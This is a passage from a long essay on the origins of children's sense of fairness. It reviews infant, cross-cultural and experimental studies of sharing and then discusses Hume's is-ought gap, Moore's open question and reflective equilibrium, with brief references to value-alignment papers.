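An early expectation supports nativism only to the extent that infants had too little experience to learn it. The best evidence by that measure is that 4-month-olds look longer when one puppet gets both cookies, since infants of that age have seen very few people share out food. If large studies in other laboratories confirmed the result, an empiricist would have trouble explaining it. Even so, infants might be born expecting only that everyone gets something, and more would be needed to turn that expectation into a standard that people can break. The 9-month-olds were indifferent when the puppets were lifeless or when the woman only uncovered the cookies. This fits an inborn concern with how agents treat one another, but it also fits what an infant could learn at mealtimes, where people hand food to other people and not to objects.

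The argument from lack of experience is much weaker by 15 months, because infants have by then watched hundreds of meals, and those with older siblings may have seen more sharing than most. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, found that infants from one Kenyan community looked longer at equal than at unequal divisions, which at least shows that the usual expectation is not universal at that age. Experience could also explain Bian's results, since children of one and a half could have been born ready to favour their own group or could have seen their families do it. If the preference for fair sharers holds up in larger tests, it will be some evidence that infants evaluate people, but it appears late enough for them to have learned whom it is useful to approach.

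What children do between three and eight has no direct bearing on the dispute. Inborn traits can appear late, as adult teeth do, so the selfishness of Fehr's 3-year-olds doesn't refute nativism. The fact that 3-year-olds endorse equal sharing doesn't support it either, because adults have been telling them to share for much of their lives. The null result from ManyBabies removes one reason to believe in inborn moral evaluation but gives no reason to reject it. A better test is to compare children whose experience differs and see whether their sense of fairness differs too.

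## What experience changes in children's sense of fairness

Older children share more fairly than younger ones, but they have more mature brains as well as more experience, so the change with age doesn't show that experience caused it. Comparing children with different experience is therefore a good test of the playground reply only if the children are equally mature. Watching children at play doesn't meet that standard. Comparing children of the same age from different homes or societies comes closer, although they may differ in other ways too. The best method is to assign children at random to different experiences, which a few researchers have done.

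### What children learn from each other

Jean Piaget opened *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) with the game of marbles, because Swiss boys ran it without adults. He asked boys aged from about 4 to 13 to teach him the rules, then asked whether they could invent a new rule and whether playing by it would be fair. Younger boys said that the rules came from their fathers, the town authorities or God, and that nobody could change them, though these boys constantly broke them. From about age ten, boys thought that the players could change any rule if everybody agreed.

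Piaget found a similar shift in children's ideas about justice. When an adult in one of his stories gave one child more chores than another, younger children often called this fair because the adult had ordered it. Older children objected that the chores were unequal, and the oldest made allowances for circumstances. He concluded that the sense of justice grows mainly from cooperation among equals. Adults can reinforce it, but children often acquire it in spite of adults. An adult can overrule a child, so the two don't have to find terms they both accept. Boys who want to play marbles together have to agree on terms to have a game.

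The mechanism is plausible, but Piaget's interviews can't test it. His ten-year-olds had played more marbles than his six-year-olds, but they had also had four more years to mature. Boys gave up marbles in their early teens, so the oldest players had no older boys to defer to, and they may have felt free to change the rules just because they were in charge. To separate these explanations, Piaget would have had to compare boys who had played a lot with boys of the same age who had hardly played.

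Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel (1978) recorded what happened in preschools when a child did something wrong. If one child hit another or took her toy, the victim cried or protested, and adults pointed out the harm. If a child broke one of the school's conventions, the other children mostly ignored it, while adults talked about rules and order. Nucci and Nucci (1982) later observed school-age children in free play. These children did respond to breaches of convention, often with ridicule, but they responded to harmful or unfair acts by talking about the injury or loss, or by retaliating.

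The observations therefore give some support to Prinz's claim that adults react differently to the two kinds of offence. They also suggest that other children do a good deal of the teaching. But the observations show only what children have the chance to learn from, not whether they learn from it.

Some researchers have asked children whether an authority can make a bad act all right. Donna Weston and Turiel (1980) told children aged 5 to 11 about schools with unusual policies. Most accepted that a school could let children undress in the playground, but not that it could let them hit each other. Judith Smetana (1981) found that even preschool children thought that hitting someone, taking her apple or refusing to share a toy would still be wrong if there were no rule against it.

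Turiel argues that if children had learned "wrong" to mean whatever adults forbid, they would change their verdict when a teacher permitted the act. They don't, so he thinks they must be judging the act by what it does to the victim. This conflicts with Piaget's view that young children think adult orders settle what is fair. But most of the acts in these experiments hurt someone or took away something the victim already had. A teacher's permission might matter more to children when the act is unevenly dividing stickers that nobody owns yet.

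Despite this disagreement, Piaget and Turiel are both constructivists. Constructivism is a third view alongside nativism and empiricism, and it holds that children work out the concept of fairness by reasoning about what happens to them and to others. Cal takes Ana's sticker, sees her cry, remembers how he felt when another child took his, and concludes that he had no more right to hers than that child had to his. He needed these experiences as data, but nobody had to label them fair or unfair for him to judge that taking the sticker was unfair.

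Constructivists can therefore accept the origin claim if "learning from experience" includes this kind of reasoning. But the experiments on permission don't establish constructivism. Adults may teach children both that hitting is wrong and that it stays wrong whoever allows it, and the results are also compatible with nativism. They count only against the crudest account of moral learning, in which children memorise what adults forbid.

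### Siblings, sharing and preschool

If children learn fairness by dealing with other children, infants with siblings or classmates should expect fair shares sooner than others of the same age. In *Developmental differences in infants’ fairness expectations from 6 to 15 months*, Ziv and Sommerville (2016) tested 150 infants and found that they began to look longer at a 3:1 division than at an equal one between 6 and 12 months of age. Around the time of this change, infants who had started to share in everyday life were more likely to look longer at the unequal division. Among older infants, having siblings and handing things over when asked both predicted how strongly they responded to unfair divisions.

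The finding about siblings is the most useful of these because an infant's interest in people cannot affect whether the infant has an older sibling. That interest might, however, explain why some infants both share early and notice how others share, without either causing the other. Families with several children may still differ from families with one, for example in how long the parents leave an infant to watch other people. The effect also appeared only at 12 to 15 months, and the study included just 25 infants with siblings.

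A Swedish team failed to find the sibling effect in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*. They showed 54 toddlers, all about 18 months old, a cartoon in which a mouse delivers four bananas to two monkeys. The screen then showed a 3:1 division on one side and a 2:2 division on the other. The researchers gave each toddler a score:

score = (time on unequal − time on equal) / (time on both)

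A toddler who looked equally long at both sides scores 0, and one who looked only at the unequal side scores 1. The average was 0.13, and 35 of the 54 toddlers looked longer at the unequal side. Toddlers with siblings scored slightly lower than those without, contrary to the sibling hypothesis, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.27, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations). This may not be a fair test of Piaget, because all the siblings were older, and an older sibling is hardly an equal partner.

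Preschool did seem to matter. The 12 toddlers who had attended for at least a month spent about 66 per cent of their looking time on the unequal side, compared with 54 per cent for the other 42 (mean scores 0.31 and 0.08, d = 0.72, p = 0.033). The difference is sizeable, but it depends on 12 children and was one of several comparisons in the study, which makes a chance result more likely. Parents who choose an early start at preschool may also differ from other parents.

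The team also recorded how parents talked to their toddlers about ten pictures, such as one of children with unequal slices of cake. Toddlers whose parents said more about thoughts, wishes and feelings did not respond more to unfair shares. This result fits Piaget's view, but one session with a picture book is a small sample of what a parent says, and most of these parents had degrees and may have talked in similar ways.

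Even a solid sibling effect would not show what infants learn from their siblings. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues found signs that 9-month-olds expect fairness when there are only two cookies to divide. If they are right, siblings might help infants apply an existing expectation to larger numbers of items, rather than teach them the expectation itself.

### Counting and the merit rule

Children in industrial societies usually give everyone the same share at first and take merit into account later. In *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks*, Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues suspected that learning to count contributes to this change. This is hard to test in Boston, where children of the same age can mostly count equally well. Tsimane' children, whose people farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest, learn to count in the same steps, but some finish years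 before others. Researchers there can therefore compare children of the same age who can and can't count.

The team tested 70 children aged 3 to 12. They told each child that two others had gone to pick bananas. One had worked hard and brought back 18, and the other had not worked hard and brought back 4. The child then divided either four or ten paper cookies between them. The team excluded from the analysis 9 children who couldn't say who had worked harder and 5 who gave the harder worker the smaller share.

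Of the remaining children, 17 of the 23 who could count (74 per cent) gave more to the harder worker, compared with 14 of the 33 who could not (42 per cent). The paper's text reverses the figures for the second group at one point, but its raw data and its breakdown by number of cookies both give 14. After adjustment for age and the number of cookies, the odds of rewarding the harder worker were about 4.6 times as high for children who could count (p = 0.033). Neither age (p = 0.68) nor years of school made a detectable difference.

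This is better evidence than an age trend because it separates a particular skill from general maturation. But it is a correlation in 56 children, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that some other ability correlated with counting could explain it. Children who learn quickly might pick up both number words and the local view of what hard workers deserve.

If counting is responsible for the change, it probably doesn't work by teaching children what merit is. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, pointed out in an interview with MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that very young children give more to the person with more merit if they are forced to choose. For example, when Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2012) gave three-year-olds one big cookie and one small one to hand out, the children tended to give the big one to whoever had contributed more. Gibson's team proposes that younger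 children know who deserves more but can't work out how much more. An equal split avoids the problem because a child can deal out cookies one at a time without knowing any numbers.

The raw data fit this explanation only partly. Dividing ten cookies in proportion to the bananas would give the harder worker about eight. None of the 11 counters with ten cookies gave eight. Five gave seven, two gave six, one gave all ten, and three split them equally. So these children weren't applying the exact merit rule, as someone who divides 12 stickers 6/4/2 does. They seem to have decided the harder worker should get more and then picked an amount that looked reasonable. Perhaps counting makes children confident enough to depart from equal shares, even when they don't calculate proportional ones.

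Either way, lessons in counting may have changed how these children shared, even though the lessons had nothing to do with sharing. A record of every time a child had seen things shared out would not include those lessons.

### Children of the same age in different societies

Comparing societies is another way to hold maturity roughly constant, since a ten-year-old in Peru has had as long to grow up as a ten-year-old in Canada. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015), the largest such study of inequity, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children in each pair sat face to face while an experimenter placed treats on two trays. One child, the actor, could pull a green handle to deliver the treats or a red one to tip them all into a bowl so that neither child got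 any.

Each actor faced 16 offers. Half were equal, with one treat for each child. The other half were unequal, and each actor saw only one kind, either one treat for her and four for her partner or the reverse. If an actor rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones, the researchers inferred that she minded the inequality.

In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that gave them less than another child (disadvantageous inequity), by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada and by 10 in Mexico. Children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject offers that gave them more (advantageous inequity), and they did so several years later.

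The second result is easy to misread, because the two kinds of rejection don't cost the same. In a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a person who dislikes inequality values an outcome at

U = own amount − α × (how far behind she is) − β × (how far ahead she is)

where α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Rejecting an offer gives both children nothing, so U is 0. When Ana gets one treat and Cal four, accepting gives her 1 − 3α, and she should reject if α is more than 1/3. When she gets four and Cal one, accepting gives her 4 − 3β, and she should reject only if β is more than 4/3. She has to mind being ahead four times as much as she would have to mind being behind.

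If Ana's β is 1, she would gladly hand Cal one of her four treats, because she would lose one treat but shrink her lead from three to one, which is worth 2 to her. But the apparatus doesn't allow her to hand anything over, and she will accept four treats to his one. The children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal may therefore have disliked being ahead, even though the study shows that they wouldn't give up four treats to prevent it. A local rule against wasting food can't be the whole explanation, because children in all seven societies rejected unequal offers when they were behind, and that also threw away five treats.

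Blake and colleagues consider several ways experience might produce the difference. Western parents may encourage children to think about their reputations earlier, or children who grow up where strangers often trade may see more equal dealing. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who could have passed on Western norms, though Blake and colleagues present this only as a possibility. In the Mexican village of about 500 people, many of the pairs already knew each other, which may be why children there were slow to reject a disadvantage. The comparison covers only seven societies, which differ in religion, wealth, schooling and much else, so it can't single out one cause.

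Children in different societies also give different weight to work. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello had children from three societies divide what they had earned together. German children shared in close proportion to what each had contributed. Children from the Samburu, Kenyan herders among whom elders hold authority, took no account of contribution. Those from a Namibian community that lives partly by hunting and gathering shared most equally, and contribution played only a small part. Evidently, not every child comes to share by merit just by growing older, though many Western adults regard that rule as common sense. Within Israel, Mordecai Nisan (1984) found that children from kibbutzim favoured equal shares more than city children of the same age did.

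Samburu infants may already differ from Western ones. In Meristo and Zeidler's study, Samburu infants in Kenya looked longer at equal divisions, while Swedish infants in the same age range, 12 to 20 months, looked longer at unequal ones. Infants from another Kenyan people, the Kikuyu, showed no preference. If longer looking showed surprise, the Samburu infants had expected unequal shares, which would fit what Schäfer found in older Samburu children. But the three groups together included only 54 infants, so the study needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

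Children in different societies may learn different rules but learn them in the same way. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied eight societies in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. How generously adults behaved depended on what other members of their society judged to be the correct norm. The researchers also presented children with new norms. Children's readiness to follow these norms developed similarly in all eight societies during middle childhood, the same period in which their behaviour began to differ between societies.

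This explains how a shared capacity could produce different habits. Children everywhere become more responsive to what people around them think is right, and communities then lead them in different directions. The capacity need not contain anything about fairness, since it would also help a child learn table manners. Children who follow a norm that an adult has just described may simply be obeying, so the result is better evidence about what children do than about what they consider fair.

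*Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies to see when they would punish someone for being selfish to somebody else. They began to do so in middle childhood, at similar ages in each society. The selfishness was not directed at the children themselves, so their willingness to punish it is one of the better signs that children in very different places come to treat fairness as a standard for everyone. The similar timing could reflect maturation, or experiences that children in all six societies have at about the same age.

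### Changing the experience on purpose

When researchers assign children to experiences at random, the groups should on average be equally mature and come from similar families. Alexander Cappelen, John List, Anya Samek and Bertil Tungodden (2020) used such an experiment in *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences*. At the age of 3 or 4, children had been randomly assigned to a full-time preschool, to a programme that taught their parents to support their learning and paid the parents for taking part, or to a control group that received neither. When the children were 7 or 8, the researchers gave them real rewards to divide.

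The children who had gone to preschool took a more egalitarian view of what was fair than the control group did. Children whose parents had joined the programme gave more weight to efficiency relative to fairness. Someone who cares about efficiency might prefer giving Ana 7 stickers and Cal 3 to giving them 4 each, because the total is 10 stickers rather than 8.

Of the studies of everyday experience, this one provides the strongest evidence for the playground reply, because differences in maturity can't easily explain its results and the effects lasted for several years. It also makes the preschool difference among the Swedish toddlers more believable, though the two studies measured different things at different ages. It doesn't show whether Piaget was right about the source, because preschool gives children both peers to quarrel with and teachers who tell them to share. The effect of the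 parenting programme suggests that adults have more influence than Piaget allowed. The children in the control group also had playmates, meals and quarrels, so the experiment compares different amounts and kinds of experience, not experience with none.

Adult instruction is easier to isolate in a laboratory. In *The moral, or the story?* (2020), Rottman, Zizik and colleagues tested whether they could persuade children to abandon the rule they already used. Each child, aged between six and eight, heard about two others, one of whom had done three times as much of a task, and divided eight prizes between them. Nearly all the children either split the prizes equally or gave more to the one who had done more. The researchers then argued for the rule the child had not used, and a second experimenter asked the child to divide prizes for a similar task.

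Some children switch rules without any persuasion. To find out how many, the researchers read 32 children a book of facts about beavers, and 7 of them switched. The results of the attempts at persuasion can be set beside that figure:

| What the children heard | Number of children | Switched to the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about beavers | 32 | 22% |
| A story about beavers who change how they divide wood | 70 | 23% |
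| A short statement from an adult about the prizes | 101 | 67% |
| A story or video about prizes in an art class | 77 | 47% |
| The same story or video, tested about three weeks later | 68 | 59% |

After the adult made a 59-word statement that called the other rule "a much better way" and gave a reason, two thirds of the children changed their minds. It made no clear difference whether the reason concerned the children's feelings or what they deserved. Of the children who had rewarded work, 81 per cent switched to equal shares, while 61 per cent of those who had shared equally switched to rewarding work, but the main analysis found no reliable difference in this experiment.

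The story about the beavers failed because the children didn't apply its lesson to children and stickers. They had understood the lesson, since most of them agreed afterwards that the beavers should divide their wood in the new way. Rottman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which young children watched a television episode about a three-legged dog, which was meant to teach tolerance of disability. Most of them thought it was about dogs, and some became less tolerant of disabled people. An example teaches a rule only if the learner sees which of its features matter, and a child may reasonably think that what is fair for beavers has little to do with stickers.

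When the researchers rewrote the story so that a teacher was giving prizes to pupils, it worked about as well as a video of the teacher explaining the same thing. The lasting effect is less certain than it appears from the table. The researchers compared the results after three weeks with the 22 per cent who had switched within a single session. More children might switch by chance over three weeks, and a control group that returned after the same delay would have shown how many. The 22 per cent is also a rough estimate, since with 32 children the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 39 per cent. A switching rate of 67 per cent is well above that range, but the 45 per cent who had moved from equal shares to merit three weeks after hearing the story is not far above it.

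The children may also have been doing what they thought the adults wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by having the first experimenter leave the room and by telling the children that the second set of tasks was "totally different". Those who switched usually gave new reasons, which suggests that they were doing more than following an instruction, though they may have been repeating an adult's reasons without accepting them.

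The oldest children were the most likely to change their minds. In the art-class experiment, 63 per cent of the eight-year-olds switched on the same day, compared with 36 per cent of the six-year-olds. This conflicts with Piaget's view that younger children defer to adults more. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers noticed the age difference only when exploring the data, and it was no longer clearly significant once they allowed for which rule the children had heard defended. Still, nothing in these experiments suggests that children stop listening to adults about fairness as they grow up.

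### What varies and what appears everywhere

In the experiments and comparisons above, experience changed how much weight children gave to work, equality or the total in a fair division, and probably whether they would give up an advantage. Preschool and a few sentences from an adult both had such effects on children of comparable maturity, so maturation alone can't explain the changes.

In every society where researchers have looked, children come to refuse a smaller share than a partner's and become more responsive to norms. The refusal is weaker evidence of a shared sense of fairness than it seems. According to *The Developmental Foundations of Human Fairness*, by McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, children reject such offers out of spite, to stop the other child from getting more, and some other animals behave in broadly similar ways. A child can want this without having any view about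 what either of them is owed. McAuliffe and colleagues see clearer signs of a human sense of fairness when children punish people who are unfair to others, which starts at about six, and when they turn down a larger share, which starts at about eight in some societies.

Nativists can accept that experience changes children's sense of fairness. If morality is like grammar, people are born with a range of possible rules and experience selects among them, much as it determines whether a child grows up speaking Welsh or Japanese. But patterns found in every society don't favour nativism, because children everywhere have to share food, lose things they wanted and hear adults object. A constructivist would expect these experiences to lead to similar conclusions even in societies with little else in common.

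Researchers could make progress by teaching children a rule they don't already use. The children in Rottman's experiments switched between equal shares and rewards for work, and nearly all of them had one of these rules before anyone tried to persuade them. The researchers didn't try to convince them that the tallest child should get everything, or that whoever did less should get more. If a few sentences from an adult could make children call such divisions fair, and object on a stranger's behalf when somebody broke the new rule, there would be little reason to suppose they are born with a limited set of options. If the children refused, nativists would have some support, but an empiricist could explain the refusal too, because six-year-olds have already spent years learning what counts as a reason for a larger share.

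## From what people do to what they ought to do

In Rottman's experiment, a few sentences from an adult led most children to change how they divided prizes. Psychologists can explain this change without deciding whether the new rule was fairer than the old one. According to the warrant claim, data about people also settle which rule is fairer. On this view, if most children in a class share equally, or approve of doing so, that makes equal shares fair there. The two best-known arguments against views of this kind come from David Hume and G. E. Moore.

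### Hume's gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without any explanation, start to write about how things ought to be. He thought they owed their readers an account of how the one could follow from the other. Applied to the playground, his point becomes this argument:

1. In a valid argument, the conclusion adds nothing that the premises do not already contain.
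2. "Most children here split equally" contains nothing about what anyone ought to do.
3. "Children here ought to split equally" is about what they ought to do.
4. So the claim about what they ought to do does not follow from the claim about what most of them do.

Children may still be right to split equally, but the number of people who do so can't be the whole reason. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), a paper about giving values to machines, illustrates the gap with the less appealing inference that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

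The first premise needs careful wording because, as the logician Arthur Prior pointed out, "P" entails "P or Q", whatever Q is. So "most children here split equally" entails "either most children here split equally or Ana ought to give Cal her stickers", which contains an "ought". But this doesn't establish that Ana ought to give Cal her stickers. Kim and colleagues therefore adopt a more careful formulation from the philosopher Daniel Singer, that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion.

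A defender of the warrant claim could add the premise that children ought to do whatever most children here do. This would make the argument valid, but the new premise is an "ought" that doesn't follow from counting what children do. It is also implausible, because it implies that big children ought to go first wherever they usually do. Kim and colleagues reject the similar premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people, pointing out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have practised slavery.

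No learning from examples is deductively valid. A hundred days of 4/4/4 don't entail 4/4/4 tomorrow, so she could also object that Hume's standard is too high. But to treat the headcount as even weak evidence about what children ought to do, she needs some reason to think that what children do tends to match what they ought to do, and counting more children won't give her one.

### Moore's open question

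Hume's argument would fail if "fair" simply meant "accepted by the class", because a premise about acceptance would then already contain the conclusion. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) is meant to rule this out. He wrote about "good", but one can make the same argument about "fair":

1. If "fair" meant "accepted by the class", nobody who understood both expressions could seriously ask, "The class accepts this split, but is it fair?" It would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
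2. People who understand both expressions can seriously ask this.
3. So "fair" does not mean "accepted by the class".
4. The same reasoning works for every other description in non-moral terms.
5. So fairness is not a natural property, meaning one that observation or science could discover.

Moore gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to identifying goodness with a natural property. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the name now stands for reducing prescriptions to descriptions, which makes it easy to confuse with Hume's point. Hume's argument is about which conclusions follow from which premises, while Moore's draws a conclusion about what fairness is from what a word means.

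Most naturalists reject the last step. Someone in 1700 could have understood the word "water" and still wondered whether water was made of simpler substances, yet water turned out to be H2O. Two expressions can therefore differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates how people use it over time. If people's use of "fair" responds, in the long run, to whether a way of sharing lets them keep cooperating without resentment, then fairness might be the property of letting them do so. Investigators could discover this even though people who hadn't heard of the discovery could still wonder whether it was true.

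This reply weakens Moore's argument, but it supports the warrant claim less than it might seem to. Something is water because it consists of H2O, not because people call it water. If Boyd is right, records of what people call fair could help investigators find out what fairness is, but those verdicts still wouldn't make a split fair.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's theory with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet just like Earth except that its lakes contain a different chemical, XYZ. When people there talk about "water", they mean XYZ. A visitor from Earth who calls water H2O isn't contradicting a local who denies it, because they are talking about different stuff. Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet where people use moral words for the same purposes as we do, but where different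 properties regulate those words. Suppose that merit regulates the use of "fair" on Earth and equality regulates it on Twin Earth:

1. If Boyd's theory is right, "fair" refers to rewarding work on Earth and to equal shares on Twin Earth.
2. A child from Earth who calls 6/4/2 fair and a child from Twin Earth who calls it unfair would then not disagree, any more than the two speakers disagree about water.
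3. But they do disagree about whether the split is fair.
4. So Boyd's theory is wrong.

Real children could have a disagreement like the one in this example. In Schäfer's study, German children shared according to contribution, but Samburu children did not. If a German child and a Samburu child had to divide stickers together and quarrelled over what was fair, few of us would think they merely meant different things by "fair".

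A naturalist can reply that some deeper property, such as the one about cooperation, regulates the word on both planets, and that one planet is wrong about which splits have it, so the two children do disagree. But Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that the planets differ at the deeper level as well. Another reply is that the children disagree about what to do with the stickers, even though each speaks truly by the standards of her own planet. This seems to describe many real quarrels well, but it means that the natural facts no longer determine which child is right.

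The warrant claim has the same problem in a cruder form. If a split is fair in a class because the class accepts it, two classes with different rules have nothing to argue about.

### How a belief arose and whether it is justified

The way someone came to hold a belief may not be a reason to accept it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves. The same distinction applies to beliefs about fairness. Showing that children learned from the playground that a 4/4/4 split is fair after equal work explains why they believe it, but doesn't yet give anyone a reason to agree with them.

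Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction between pedagogy and epistemology. They grant that parents teach children how to behave by rewarding them, but deny that a history of rewards justifies the behaviour. They also reject a proposal to let machines acquire ethics through simulated evolution, because the norms that evolve need not be valid. The same objection applies to anyone who hopes nativism would supply the missing justification. Even if natural selection had given infants an expectation of equal shares, equal shares could still be unfair to whoever did all the work. Whether the playground reply is right about where the concept came from therefore makes no difference to the warrant claim.

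The origin of a belief can still give someone a reason to doubt it. Suppose the biggest children taught Cal that the biggest go first. They would have taught him this whether or not it was fair, so their teaching is no evidence that it is. Once he realises this, he should look for other support for the belief, which might still be true. Perhaps children learn about fairness more reliably from quarrels in which everyone can answer back than from the orders of whoever is strongest. Piaget's preference for cooperation among equals could be defended on this ground, but the defence would need a judgement about fairness to explain why one kind of quarrel is more reliable than another.

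### How children get from "is" to "ought"

Young children seem to move easily from what people do to what they ought to do, the step that Hume questioned. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in Germany, each with 48 three-year-olds. An adult pulled an object and a sort of tool out of a bag, laughed in surprise, and did something pointless with them, such as using a piece of wood to push the object along the table. She either showed the action to the child, did it on purpose without paying the child any attention, or did it by accident and said "Oops!" A puppet called Max, who had been asleep, then got much the same result by a different method, for instance by laying the wood on top of the object before pushing. Nobody had told the children that there was a right way to do it.

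In the first experiment the things came out of the adult's own bag, and some of the tools looked designed for a purpose. In the second they were junk from a rubbish bag. Each child saw four such actions, so she could protest up to four times. The average numbers of protests were:

| What the adult did | Things from her own bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the child the action | 1.56 | 0.94 |
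| Did it on purpose, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after a deliberate action than after an accident, and it made no detectable difference whether the adult had been teaching them. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see norms where there are none.

The results are suggestive, but even after deliberate actions, children protested in only about 20 to 40 per cent of the trials. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy. The researchers counted "You should not do it this way!" as a protest, but also "He does it differently!", which might only report a difference. The warm-up may also have affected the results. Children first watched an adult use a toy properly and then saw the puppet get it wrong, and the researchers kept only those who had corrected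 or helped the puppet at least once. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a general habit of correcting the puppet would have led to just as many protests after accidents. But the children might have learned more specifically that the puppet is wrong whenever it departs from what an adult did on purpose.

Children also infer what members of a group ought to do from what the group does. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, told children aged 4 to 13 and adults about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and then introduced a Hibble who had the habits of a Glerk. The habits were harmless, and nobody had said they were compulsory. The children disapproved of this Hibble, though older children disapproved less, and it made no difference whether the two groups were competing or cooperating. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world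 should be*, adults did not share the children's disapproval. Children were also more tolerant when the researchers said "this one listens to this kind of music" than when they said "Hibbles listen to this kind of music". In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Roberts says that children are somewhat accepting even of stomping on animals if the group typically does it.

In other settings, adults move from what people do to what they ought to do. Cecilia Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey in 30 European countries about questionable behaviour such as paying cash to avoid tax. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. This is only a correlation, and people may exaggerate how common their own vices are. But *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports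 six studies, with 2,671 participants, that varied what people were told about how common a behaviour was. This changed their beliefs about what they ought to do.

Children's beliefs may be harder to shift than the experiments with Hibbles suggest. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, tested 234 American children aged six to nine. Hearing how common a behaviour was influenced the children's judgements, except about personal preferences, but it didn't consistently change beliefs they already held. Children already have beliefs about sharing but not about what Hibbles should eat, so how common a behaviour is may affect their judgements about fairness less than their judgements about Hibbles.

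Tworek and Cimpian explain how people move from "is" to "ought", and five studies with 629 children and adults support their explanation. People tend to explain a regularity by the nature of the things involved. They suppose that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook the historical accidents behind the custom. They can then easily conclude that giving roses is good. If this is right, children fill the gap that Hume pointed out between "is" and "ought" by assuming that people do a thing because there is something good about doing it. The assumption is sometimes sensible, since some customs survive because they work well, but others survive because they suit the people with the power to keep them going.

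Both sides of the original dispute can cite these findings in support. The sceptic can point out that the adult in Schmidt's experiment had made up the action on the spot, so there was no norm for the children to observe, and the "ought" must have come from them. The empiricist can reply that the children would have had no norm to enforce if they hadn't seen the action, and that they learned everything specific about the norm, down to how to hold the piece of wood, by watching. Both are right, because the children learned what the norm was from what they saw and added the judgement that people ought to follow it.

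The children bring an inductive bias towards treating a deliberate action as the way one does things. This bias isn't specific to fairness, but it is normative, and Nichols's statistical account needed a learner who already had the idea of a violation. Schmidt's three-year-olds evidently had something like that idea and applied it readily. The experiment can't show whether they were born with it, because by the age of three they had heard "no!" and "not like that!" many times. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, looked for an earlier form of it in 11-month-olds. Infants' pupils widened when a group disapproved of someone who had behaved like everyone else, or approved of someone who hadn't. This suggests that infants expect conformity to win approval, but that is still a prediction about what others will do.

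None of this supports the warrant claim, because people's readiness to infer an "ought" is very weak evidence that the inference is justified. The children in Schmidt's experiment drew a false conclusion, since there was no right way to push the object.

### Judgements as revisable evidence

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, which uses judgements about cases but leaves them open to revision. He noted that Nelson Goodman had justified rules of logic in a similar way. We begin with our considered judgements, leaving out any that we made while upset or frightened, or when we stood to gain from the answer. Then we look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise one or the other until the principles and judgements agree.

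Suppose Ana starts with three judgements: equal shares are fair after equal work; a 6/4/2 split is fair when the children collected 6, 4 and 2 pieces of litter; and it would be unfair to give Cal less if he collected only 2 because he had a broken arm. "Share by pieces collected" fits the first two judgements but conflicts with the third. "Share by effort" fits the third, and also the second if effort explains why the piles differed. But it implies that a boy who worked hard all morning in a corner of the playground with no litter should get as many stickers as she does. Any judgement or principle is open to revision, so Ana might accept this and give up her feeling that he has earned nothing, or keep the feeling and change the principle again.

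This is a middle position between the sceptic and the defender of data. Judgements about cases count as evidence, so examples can teach Ana what is fair. But she may come to reject a judgement that everyone in her class shares, so their agreement doesn't make it correct.

The method also avoids Hume's gap, at least for Ana, because she starts from a normative claim, "it would be unfair to give Cal less", rather than a fact about herself, "I think that it would be unfair". Someone who collects other people's judgements has only facts about what they think. To draw a conclusion about fairness, she must add the premise that their judgement is worth something. This is much more modest than the premise that people ought to do what most people do, because she can accept it for some people and not others, and withdraw it when she learns that they had something to gain. But she still can't get it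 from her records alone.

### When every example is unjust

Richard Brandt objected that making a set of beliefs consistent doesn't make them credible if none of them was credible to begin with. For example, if the biggest children in a class always choose first and take the most, and everyone calls this fair, the principle "bigger children deserve more" fits every judgement. The children seem to have reached equilibrium without having to revise anything.

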